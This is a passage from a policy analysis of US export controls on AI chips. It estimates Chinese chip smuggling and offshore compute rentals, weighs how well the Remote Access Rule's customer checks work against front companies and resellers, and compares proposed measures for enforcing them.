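The CNAS estimate of about 140,000 chips comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reused much of this method, with 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and annual sales of 204 to 12,000 chips each. Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million, which is why the ranges are so wide.

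Epoch AI also made an estimate from the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left the legal supply chain, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to account for false claims and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it on the assumption that about a quarter of all diversion is detected. It based that share partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the market method gave 700,000.

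Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and Megaspeed denies any diversion. A single case can also change an estimate substantially, as when ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS figures, so the agreement between the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks.

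C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips from companies without credentials, as part of contracts worth millions of dollars. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Both counts include only what C4ADS could find in documents.

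These counts are much smaller than the estimates, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips that the records name. They are more useful as evidence of how much buyers feared exposure. Most of the universities and institutes have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry, yet their purchases appear in Chinese government records. Buyers who worried about being found out would presumably have kept the chips' names out of the paperwork, as some may have done.

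Smuggled chips can partly replace rented ones. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled is about half of the 1.2 million H100s that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent in large clusters abroad. Smuggling could supply a ministry that needs 500 chips, but in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Epoch AI considers it unlikely that smuggling could supply the millions needed to close much of the gap with the largest American cloud companies.

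### States with no chips of their own

Most countries covered by the Remote Access Rule have far fewer resources than China. South Sudan, for example, has no chip industry, no large AI cluster and no known network for smuggling servers. A hidden rental would also be expensive for its government, because the evasion premium is highest for small customers.

Small states can do a great deal without reaching the threshold, so the checks may not constrain them the most. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s. A customer with 757 H100s could do the same computation in about five months. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese developers understate their computing power and raises the figure by half, which would extend the run to between seven and eight months.

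V3 dates from late 2024 and is well behind the frontier in 2026, but it was still a capable general model. Few governments need to train anything like it, because they can download a better open-weight model and adapt it with far less computing power. A shortage of money and engineers is therefore likely to constrain a small state long before the rule does.

A provider may still refuse such a customer under sanctions law, which can apply to rentals of any size. Being caught adds little to the penalties on a government already under heavy sanctions. Hosts have more to lose, and a small state cannot offer them contracts large enough to make the risk worthwhile. There seems to be no public record of such a state trying to rent a large cluster, so it is unknown whether a check would stop it.

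### How much large firms depend on offshore chips

Firms have more to lose from a check than states or non-state actors do. Alibaba, for example, has shares listed in New York, sells to customers around the world and borrows from foreign banks. A rental worth hundreds of millions of dollars has to appear in a company's accounts, where auditors, lenders and investors may ask about it. A firm that hides the rental therefore needs more people to keep the secret than an intelligence service does. If any of them reveals it, the firm could face penalties that increase with the size of its other business.

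Large firms also need many chips in one place. Estimates of how much they rent abroad differ, partly because providers do not publish the figures.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents rented abroad | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 36% |
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million | Not estimated |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 1 million | 22–24% |
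| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million in large clusters | About 20%, or a third of what can train frontier models |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 31–32% |

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, derived the lower figure from reported deals. For the upper figure, King started with all 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 and subtracted those not available to rent, such as chips reserved for American AI developers. The upper figure is the most that Chinese companies could rent, and King thinks the true number is probably close to the lower figure.

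The Institute for Progress put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026 and 8.8 million at the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute made its forecast before the Remote Access Rule, so the forecast is a rough guide to how much renting the rule could prevent.

The estimates agree more closely on the amount than on the share, which depends on how fast China adds other chips. Three of the estimated amounts are close to one million H100-equivalents. There are also large differences between firms, which a national average does not show. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centers than other Chinese developers do.

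### What losing those chips would cost in time

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. According to a source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until around the middle of 2027. The source says chips available in China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

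Z.AI, another Chinese developer, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026. A source told Reuters that the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation of their models. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation campaigns.

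Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation mainly slow updates to existing models, while limits on rented chips slow the large training runs behind new flagship models. The effect of the rule should therefore become clearer in 2027, when firms would normally have finished those runs. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* says that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind Western ones, compared with three to six months in September, but it attributes the change to both limits together.

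These predictions describe what firms would lose without the chips. They don't show that customer checks would find a firm that hid behind a front company. In its own estimate, Moonshot assumed that it would lose access completely.

### Models, measurements and expert judgment

There is very little quantitative modeling of what KYC checks achieve. No public study seems to estimate how many hidden customers the checks catch or how many would-be evaders they deter.

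In ChinaTalk's November model, the rule gives the United States six more months of lead in computing power. The model adds slightly more than a month for each 10 percent of rented capacity that the rule stops, so six months corresponds to stopping a little over half. That share is an input to the model, and if front companies and resellers preserved most of the rentals, the model would show a much smaller lead. ChinaTalk says the benefit depends on whether the Commerce Department enforces the rule.

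A different calculation suggests a smaller effect on the models themselves. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, relays an analysis by the Institute for Progress in which a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would by itself imply a lead of about 13 months. Suppose the lead grows by the same amount each time the advantage doubles. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each is worth 3.25 months. Losing a third of the computing power that can train frontier models would multiply the advantage by 1.5, which adds about 0.58 of a doubling:

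extra lead = 3.25 × log₂(1.5) ≈ 1.9 months

The institute also found that distillation recovers about half of the lead. If that continued, the net gain would be roughly one month. This is a rough calculation for China as a whole in 2026, and the loss would be larger by 2028 if rentals had otherwise kept growing. It is also a poor guide to the effect on a firm like Moonshot, which depends on rented chips far more than average.

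Recorded effects of the rule include canceled leases and halted shipments. Most involved customers whose identity the provider already knew, so they are good evidence that the rule disrupts open renting but weak evidence about evasion.

The remaining evidence is opinion. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis told The Wall Street Journal that the rule "will close the door to most Chinese lab remote access", according to Hindustan Times. Industry insiders in the same article say that renting through local companies in the United States and Europe is risky and that large enough clusters will be hard to find. Their views are consistent with the shortage of sites, but none gives figures.

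### How firms could adapt

The checks may not have a large effect on Chinese firms, which have lived with chip controls since 2022 and have become good at working around shortages. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland, describes them as responding to the restrictions with their own innovations. Z.AI claims that its GLM-5.4 model, which has 750 billion weights, matches models three or four times that size, though some of the gain could come from distillation.

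Better methods do not remove the disadvantage of having fewer chips, because competitors can usually adopt the same methods. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told The Wall Street Journal that computing shortages had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot can process, to free chips for training. Most of these shortages began before the Remote Access Rule, so they show that the firms had little spare capacity but do not measure the rule's effect.

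Licensed chips could fill much of the gap if they arrived. King reports that H200 licenses reportedly capped each customer at 75,000 chips, although approvals made public later included twice that many for Tencent. Since Nvidia says it has stopped the shipments, this route depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing that no firm can control.

Domestic supply is growing faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese chip makers have delivered 1.65 million AI chips. Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. If each performed only as well as the 910C, those 750,000 chips would equal 450,000 H100s, less than 40 percent of the capacity that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese firms rent in large clusters. Other customers also want the chips, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many more Huawei can make. ServerNews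 cites an Epoch AI estimate that Huawei's output this year will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

DeepSeek's V5, which the company is training on Huawei chips, is the strongest test of China's domestic chip supply. A competitive V5 would show that a Chinese firm can train a flagship model without renting Nvidia chips abroad. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can run reliably for long enough. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the move to domestic chips could later make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

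Many smaller firms hardly need to adapt. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that few companies building AI applications train their own models, and that those that do "don't need very high-end computing power". The checks therefore mainly constrain perhaps a dozen developers trying to compete at the frontier. Because these developers have large computing needs, visible finances and foreign business, they are more likely to switch chips, apply for licenses or accept a delay than to run a secret cluster for years.

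### What a small group needs

A criminal or terrorist group is unlikely to train a large model from scratch. It can instead download an open-weight model and use it as is or fine-tune it. The table shows the estimated cost of fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model, using the six-times rule for training FLOP, 40 percent utilization and the ordinary H100 price of $2.65 per hour. It also includes DeepSeek V3's main training run for comparison.

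| Job | H100-hours | Cost | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 30 | $80 | 4 hours |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 295 | $780 | 37 hours |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 2,950 | $7,800 | 15 days |
| Training DeepSeek V3 | 2.788 million | $7.4 million | 40 years |

A hundred million tokens is a large amount of specialized text, roughly a thousand books. The estimates leave out failed attempts and the work of preparing the data, which could easily cost more than the chips. Adjusting every weight of a model this size takes more memory than one server's eight H100s have, so a group would need two servers or a method that trains only a small number of added weights. Either way, it would use about 1 or 2 percent of the Remote Access Rule's threshold.

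Running a model costs even less. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100 can process about 0.8 million tokens an hour, which puts the cost at a little over $3 per million tokens. A much larger model, with 750 billion eight-bit weights, takes up 750 gigabytes and fits on two servers with eight H100s each. Renting both would cost about $42 an hour.

Such a group uses too few chips for the rule to apply, so it has little need to evade the checks. It can open an ordinary account, buy stolen access or run a smaller model on a computer at home.

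### Whether the danger starts with large training runs

Supporters of high thresholds can reply that a group cannot misuse a capability until some developer has created it. If the most dangerous abilities first appear in models that take 10^26 FLOP or more to train, checks on large rentals reach the few actors able to train such models. As long as those developers keep their weights private, everyone else has to use a service that can refuse requests and close accounts.

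Open weights break this chain because anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 soon after its release, according to Heffernan. A joint American and British assessment found K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the latest American models. Groups that rely on open models are therefore some way behind the frontier, but they can keep using any model they have downloaded.

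Checks on large firms can still affect small groups by delaying the next open model. If Kimi K4 is released in mid-2027 instead of January, a group that needs its abilities waits up to six months longer, unless another developer publishes an equally capable model first. American and European developers can also publish open models, and the Remote Access Rule does not restrict their compute rentals.

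The cost of reaching a given ability also keeps falling. If the computing power needed drops to a third each year, as Seferis and Fist assume, repeating DeepSeek V3 would cost about $820,000 two years after the original and $270,000 after three. A well-funded criminal organization could pay that, although it would also need skilled engineers and good data. A high threshold can thus delay the spread of abilities that no public model has yet. Once the weights of a model with those abilities are public, protection has to come from somewhere other than the compute provider.

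## Measures proposed to make evasion harder

Most proposals for stricter checks concern customers that need hundreds or thousands of chips. Many resemble the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in October 2023 in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Under that scheme, the US government would make compute providers run KYC checks on their largest customers, much as banks do to stop money laundering.

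### Egan and Heim's scheme

The scheme applies once a customer's total use passes a threshold. Egan and Heim propose initially setting it near the amount of computing power used to train GPT-4. Providers can calculate a customer's total from their billing records. They get a warning when a customer reaches 50 percent of the threshold and another at 80 percent. A customer that reaches the threshold without completing the check loses access.

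The customer supplies its incorporation papers and identifies its directors and beneficial owners. The provider checks these details against government registers, asks what the computing power is for and, where relevant, looks into companies that sublet the computing power. It reports customers that match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs might include funding from an unclear source, large data flows to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than today's best models need.

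Egan and Heim expected customers to split their work into smaller projects and to hide behind shell companies. They proposed that providers share information to counter splitting. They relied partly on the US ownership register, which was due to open in January 2024, to counter shell companies, and they suggested that a government team run its own investigations and spot checks. The Treasury has since exempted American companies from the register, which weakens this part of the proposal.

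No government seems to have adopted the whole scheme. The US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, contained parts of it, including a plan to require foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers.

### Verifying who owns and funds a customer

A customer can easily lie about its owners on a form, so verification means getting evidence from someone else, such as a company register, an auditor or the customer's bank. The Remote Access Rule makes ownership checks by data centers a condition of chip supply, but it doesn't appear to specify what evidence is good enough.

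The most useful addition is probably asking customers who finances them. A seller that asked Megaspeed who its creditors were, for example, might have learned of the assets pledged to Alibaba's subsidiary. Egan and Heim suggest that a customer that can't explain where its capital comes from could lose access.

As with checks on a reseller's customers, the cost of verifying an identity is small relative to the rental price only for large rentals. A $50,000 investigation would add 0.15 percent to the cost of renting 758 H100s for a year at $5 per chip-hour, but the same investigation would be too expensive for a small account. Verification therefore does little about false identities on small accounts.

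A determined customer would respond to verification by loosening its formal ties to the front company. It could lend to the front through a bank in a third country, or pay it generously under a long contract. A state could fund a front from accounts with no visible link to the state. Verification makes front companies slower and more expensive to set up, but it won't expose all of them. The usual objection to it is privacy, as it was to Europe's public ownership registers.

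### Naming the reseller's customers

An operator could require each reseller to identify anyone who uses more than a certain number of chips, and to impose the same requirement on the companies it sells to. This would prevent cases where every company honestly checks its direct customer but companies further up the chain never learn who the user is.

The measure is partly law already, but lawyers disagree about how many layers of customers the Remote Access Rule requires a data center to check. BIS could easily settle this in the final rule by requiring a data center to identify every user of more than, say, 100 H100s, however many companies are in between.

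Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a regional hub in Malaysia, supports safeguards that weed out bad actors but is wary of more paperwork. In an interview for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), he said that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

An intermediary would most likely respond by claiming to use the chips itself, training the model for its hidden client and handing over the weights. A list of users would show only the intermediary. An auditor could find the client by asking who pays the intermediary, but that takes more work than checking a list.

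### Adding up use by ultimate owner

Suppose the Shenzhen company rents 700 H100s in its own name from each of six unconnected data centers. Each rental is below the Remote Access Rule's threshold, but the company has 4,200 chips in total, about 5.5 times the threshold. A common body could detect this if each host reported its customers' ultimate owners and how many chips each customer used. BIS would also have to change the rule, which adds up capacity across data centers only if they are linked.

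In their December 2023 comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan proposed a lighter version in which providers would use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties compare lists and learn only which entries are on both. A provider would learn whether a customer near the threshold was also a heavy user elsewhere, but nothing about its competitors' other customers. Heim and Egan also thought that reports sent only from companies to the government could reduce the antitrust problem. US antitrust authorities had said in 2014 that a well-designed system for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

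A central body could also compare rentals with chip deliveries. If a host bought 5,000 H100s and reported the users of only 3,000, an inspector would know to ask about the other 2,000. Some of the data is already available. According to National Law Review, suppliers that use the exemption for US-headquartered companies in Southeast Asia and Brazil must report each month how many chips they delivered and to whom.

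A common body has been proposed but does not exist. It would hold a list of who is renting how much computing power, which would be valuable to spies and competitors. It would also depend on accurate ownership checks.

### Thresholds that accumulate over time

The Remote Access Rule counts how much capacity a customer has at one time, so a covered customer can keep 757 H100s for as long as it likes. Egan and Heim's threshold counts total operations. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 40 percent utilization, that customer would trigger the first warning after about six months, the second after ten and the full check after 13. Splitting a run into stages would not avoid the check if the provider knew that the same customer was behind every stage.

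Counting a developer's total computing use produces false alarms because the total includes experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run. Egan and Heim note that the total may be two to four times what the final run takes. A company whose largest run uses 4×10^24 FLOP could therefore reach a total of 10^25 FLOP without using that much to train any one model.

They expected few borderline cases, since most customers would use either very little computing power or far more than the threshold. That was reasonable in 2023 for a threshold near GPT-4's training compute, but it is less reasonable for a threshold that a few hundred H100s can reach in about a year, because many ordinary companies now rent that many.

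A customer could also close its account at 79 percent and start again under another name. An accumulating threshold therefore needs verified owners and a shared count. Neither BIS nor Congress seems to have proposed one for chip rentals.

### Reports, test purchases and rewards

American banks must report suspicious transactions, and the law protects them if the customer sues over the report. A compute provider that reports a customer may break a confidentiality clause. The Cloud Security Act, which is still a bill, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily. Lighter penalties for providers that report early would also give them less reason to avoid looking for misuse.

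Requiring providers to report suspicious customers could produce too many reports. US financial institutions file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, partly to protect themselves, and investigators can't follow up most of them. A duty limited to customers with several hundred chips would produce far fewer. Customers hiding their identity would respond by behaving like ordinary ones, so the reports are most likely to catch careless evaders.

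In a test purchase, an inspector poses as a risky customer to see what the provider asks. The shell-company experiments used the same approach by email. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, made test purchases in 2009, using a bogus company to buy sensitive military and dual-use parts from American suppliers. It then mailed dummy versions of some of the parts to a country known for passing such goods on, and nobody stopped the parcels.

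No bill seems to propose having inspectors test compute providers by posing as customers, although this would be cheap because an inspector could learn a lot before paying for any chips. The tests would expose hosts that don't ask about ownership or resale, and would give hosts a reason to take every inquiry seriously, since any inquiry could be a test. They would work less well against a host that colludes only with customers it already knows, and American inspectors would need the local government's cooperation to run them abroad.

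Informants can reveal evasion that records don't show. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would give them 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also protect them from retaliation and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. A Republican and a Democrat sponsored the bill, which passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House.

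BIS reached a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials in 2026, and an informant in a case of that size could receive a reward of between $25 million and $76 million. That may be enough to persuade an engineer or accountant at a front company to come forward. In the earlier example of a $50 million rental, evasion stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 0.475, so rewards that raised the chance from 0.3 to 0.5 would deter that customer.

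A reward for informants that depends on a fine is worth little if the front company has no assets within reach of US authorities. Informants may also fear for their families, especially if a state is behind the rental. An evader can respond by telling fewer people and choosing staff who would be in danger if they talked. Both are harder in a split operation, which needs people at many sites.

### Making chip supply depend on customer records

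This measure has gone furthest in law, because the Remote Access Rule already makes it hard for a data center without customer records to get more chips. BIS could strengthen it by granting licenses that lapse if a host fails an audit.

Nvidia has changed its position on such conditions. *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms* (Tahir, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company was resisting KYC requirements in its licenses to sell H200s to China. By November 30, Martin reports, it had promised to implement the Remote Access Rule worldwide and had asked Congress to write the rule's authority into law. Its chief executive was about to testify before Congress, so the change may be due more to political pressure than to a new view of the checks.

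Two bills in Congress could provide that authority. One of them, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House and would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access that could pose a serious risk to national security, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The act could also let the department control rentals inside the United States, which the current rule does not cover.

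The other is the AI Overwatch Act, which Eastland reports has provisions against Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centers. The White House added provisions on this subject but had not endorsed the bill by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In January David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had opposed the bill, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). He agreed with a post that said it would tie the president's hands.

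BIS could also reward good hosts by approving them in advance and letting them buy chips faster. It had such a program for data centers, but the Remote Access Rule abolished it. Holland & Knight notes that the rule keeps an exception for certain preapproved companies in the United Arab Emirates. Extending preapproval to Malaysia would give operators there a commercial reason to keep good records.

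None of this has much effect on a host that already has all the chips it wants or can buy Chinese ones.

### Checking where the chips are

Location verification can show whether a chip is where its buyer said it would be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses trusted servers at known places. The server sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is:

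distance in kilometers ≤ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

One proposed measure uses a chip's response time to limit how far away it could be. If a chip in Johor replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it is no more than 200 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Slow networks can make chips that haven't been smuggled look farther away than they are, so the method needs servers nearby.

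The Chip Security Act would put location checks into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version did not require companies to add tracking or remote shutdown to their chips, accepted some existing security practices instead, and let the Commerce Department waive parts of the law. It also required rules for reporting unauthorized chip movements and changes of end user. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that chip makers would have to report credible information about diversion.

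By December 4, congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defense package, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland writes that the bill is set to make the department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The bill has support from both parties, but an industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible.

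On November 30, Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence, its free software for checking the identity and location of chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software supports Nvidia's last three generations of data center chips but offers cryptographic proof of identity only for the newest two. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions sold. Nvidia has given no timetable, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the company has not disclosed any penalty for neoclouds that refuse.

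Location checks are useful mainly against smuggling. If the Shenzhen company rents a chip through a front in Malaysia, the check will only confirm that the chip is where it should be. Location checks also help indirectly by providing a reliable inventory of chips, which would help a common body notice unreported rentals. If smuggling becomes harder, some buyers may turn to hidden renting instead, which would make customer checks more important.

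Other hardware proposals, still at the research stage, go further. A chip could count the operations it performs, or stop working unless its owner renews a digital license. Renewal could depend on the host's customer records, which would give BIS power over chips already installed. But chip buyers would have to trust the US government not to switch off their data centers, and hackers might also find a way to use the shutdown mechanism. Nvidia argued publicly against "kill switches" in 2025, after China's internet regulator summoned it over suspected backdoors in its chips.

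### Shared standards among allies

Egan and Heim propose international cooperation modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989. The task force publishes 40 recommendations against money laundering, which members write into their own laws, and it names countries that fail to follow them. A separate network lets 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information. A similar body for computing power could agree on what a check must cover and help investigators follow a customer from one country to another.

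Shared standards would give a hidden customer fewer places to rent compute. They would also discourage American cloud companies from transferring their overseas data centers to foreign owners to escape US rules, a form of avoidance that Heim and Egan foresaw. Heim and Egan wanted to start with a list of countries that included Singapore, Japan and European states but not Malaysia or Indonesia, where much of the Chinese demand later went. An agreement without those two would be of little use now.

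No such body exists, and countries that earn money from data centers have a reason to join late or enforce its rules weakly. Joining also might not ensure compliance, since many company agents in the shell-company experiments ignored rules that their governments had formally accepted. Malaysia might be more willing to join if membership brought faster chip deliveries.

### Can BIS enforce the rules?

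All these measures need people to check that companies follow them. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) says that BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them abroad. Citing The Atlantic, it says that three or four agents at a time were guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Former officials estimate that up to 50 skilled employees left over 18 months. The department points to serious threats against Lutnick and says it has hired more agents, but gives no figures. Its inspector general began to evaluate BIS's oversight of advanced chips on November 20.

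BIS has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, up 91.5 percent, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. The money would pay for 290 new agents and raise the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* puts the enforcement part at $301 million, up from $122 million. The $301 million is less than Heim and Egan's lowest estimate of the cost of a single 10^26 FLOP training run on rented chips. The request was still before Congress in late November.

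Adding overseas officers would make the most direct difference. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS made 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, only 54 of them before shipment, and that officers at embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of the checks. Those 25 officers averaged about 65 checks each, so another 40 working at the same rate could make about 2,600 more a year.

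These checks cover every kind of controlled goods, but if one in ten of the new ones went to data centers, BIS could make 260 extra visits a year. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above ten megawatts in 2023, only a minority of which had AI chips. Regular visits to the largest foreign sites therefore look feasible. The visits would need people who can read contracts and usage records, because counting servers doesn't show who rents them.

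Penalties have already risen, from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A few cases account for much of the increase. A single $95 million penalty against the software company Cadence made up almost 90 percent of BIS's civil penalties in fiscal 2025. No compute provider seems to have been penalized yet for failing to check a customer.

In December 2024 the GAO reported that the Commerce Department had taken steps to help companies comply with the chip rules. Government training and outreach have since slowed, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026). The slowdown matters most for small neoclouds, which may break a complicated rule by accident.

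BIS may also be reluctant to enforce the Remote Access Rule. Its announcement says the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

### Do rules work without inspection?

American banking offers a useful comparison. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply across the industry after the Bank of Boston received a modest penalty of $500,000, because banks saw that the duties would be enforced. Customers also tried harder to avoid the reports.

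The Remote Access Rule seems to contradict this, since sellers halted shipments and lenders reconsidered loans within days, before BIS had time to inspect anyone. But those companies are large and visible, knew who their customers were, and could lose a great deal if the US government singled them out. A small host with a well-disguised customer faces much less risk until someone visits or an employee talks.

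Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that too many companies used to treat export controls as "a cost of doing business", and that this has changed. He also said investigators have more leads than they can handle. Higher penalties are evidence that BIS is more active, but only inspections or test purchases could show whether providers now check their customers properly. *Governing Through the Cloud* pointed out in 2024 that governments were writing AI rules without a practical way to spot-check compliance.

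### Which measures close which routes

In the table, "yes" means that a measure would make a route much harder for large customers, and "partly" means that it would raise the cost or the risk. These ratings are judgments, since nobody has tested most of the measures on compute providers.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | False identities | Front companies | Resellers | Split runs | Third-country hosts |
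|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified ownership and funding | Partly law | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Naming resellers' customers | Partly law, extent disputed | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Common count by ultimate owner | Paper | No | No | No | Yes, if owners are known | Partly |
| Accumulating threshold | Paper | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Protected reports | Bill | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
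| Test purchases | No bill for compute providers | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Rewards for informants | Bill, passed by the Senate | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Conditions on chip supply | Law | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the host needs more US chips |
| Location checks | Bill, and a Nvidia requirement | No | No | No | No | No, but useful against smuggling |
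| Shared allied standards | Paper | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| **Still open after all of them** | | Small accounts | Patient, state-funded fronts | Training for a hidden client | Runs split among well-hidden fronts | Hosts with enough chips, or with Chinese ones |

Combining three of these measures would probably give the best value for customers with more than a few hundred chips: verifying their owners and funding, identifying the users behind resellers, and adding up each owner's chips across hosts. Each measure makes up for a weakness in the others, and the cost is small compared with rentals worth tens of millions of dollars. BIS could begin with the three large sites in Johor.

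Inspectors, test purchases and rewards for informants should come next, because the reliability of the records depends on the hosts that keep them. Location checks are worth having against smuggling, especially as Nvidia's software is free, but they can't replace checks on who the customer is. A cumulative threshold can wait until there is a reliable count by owner. Shared standards would take years, so an early agreement with Malaysia and Indonesia would be more useful than a broad one that leaves them out.
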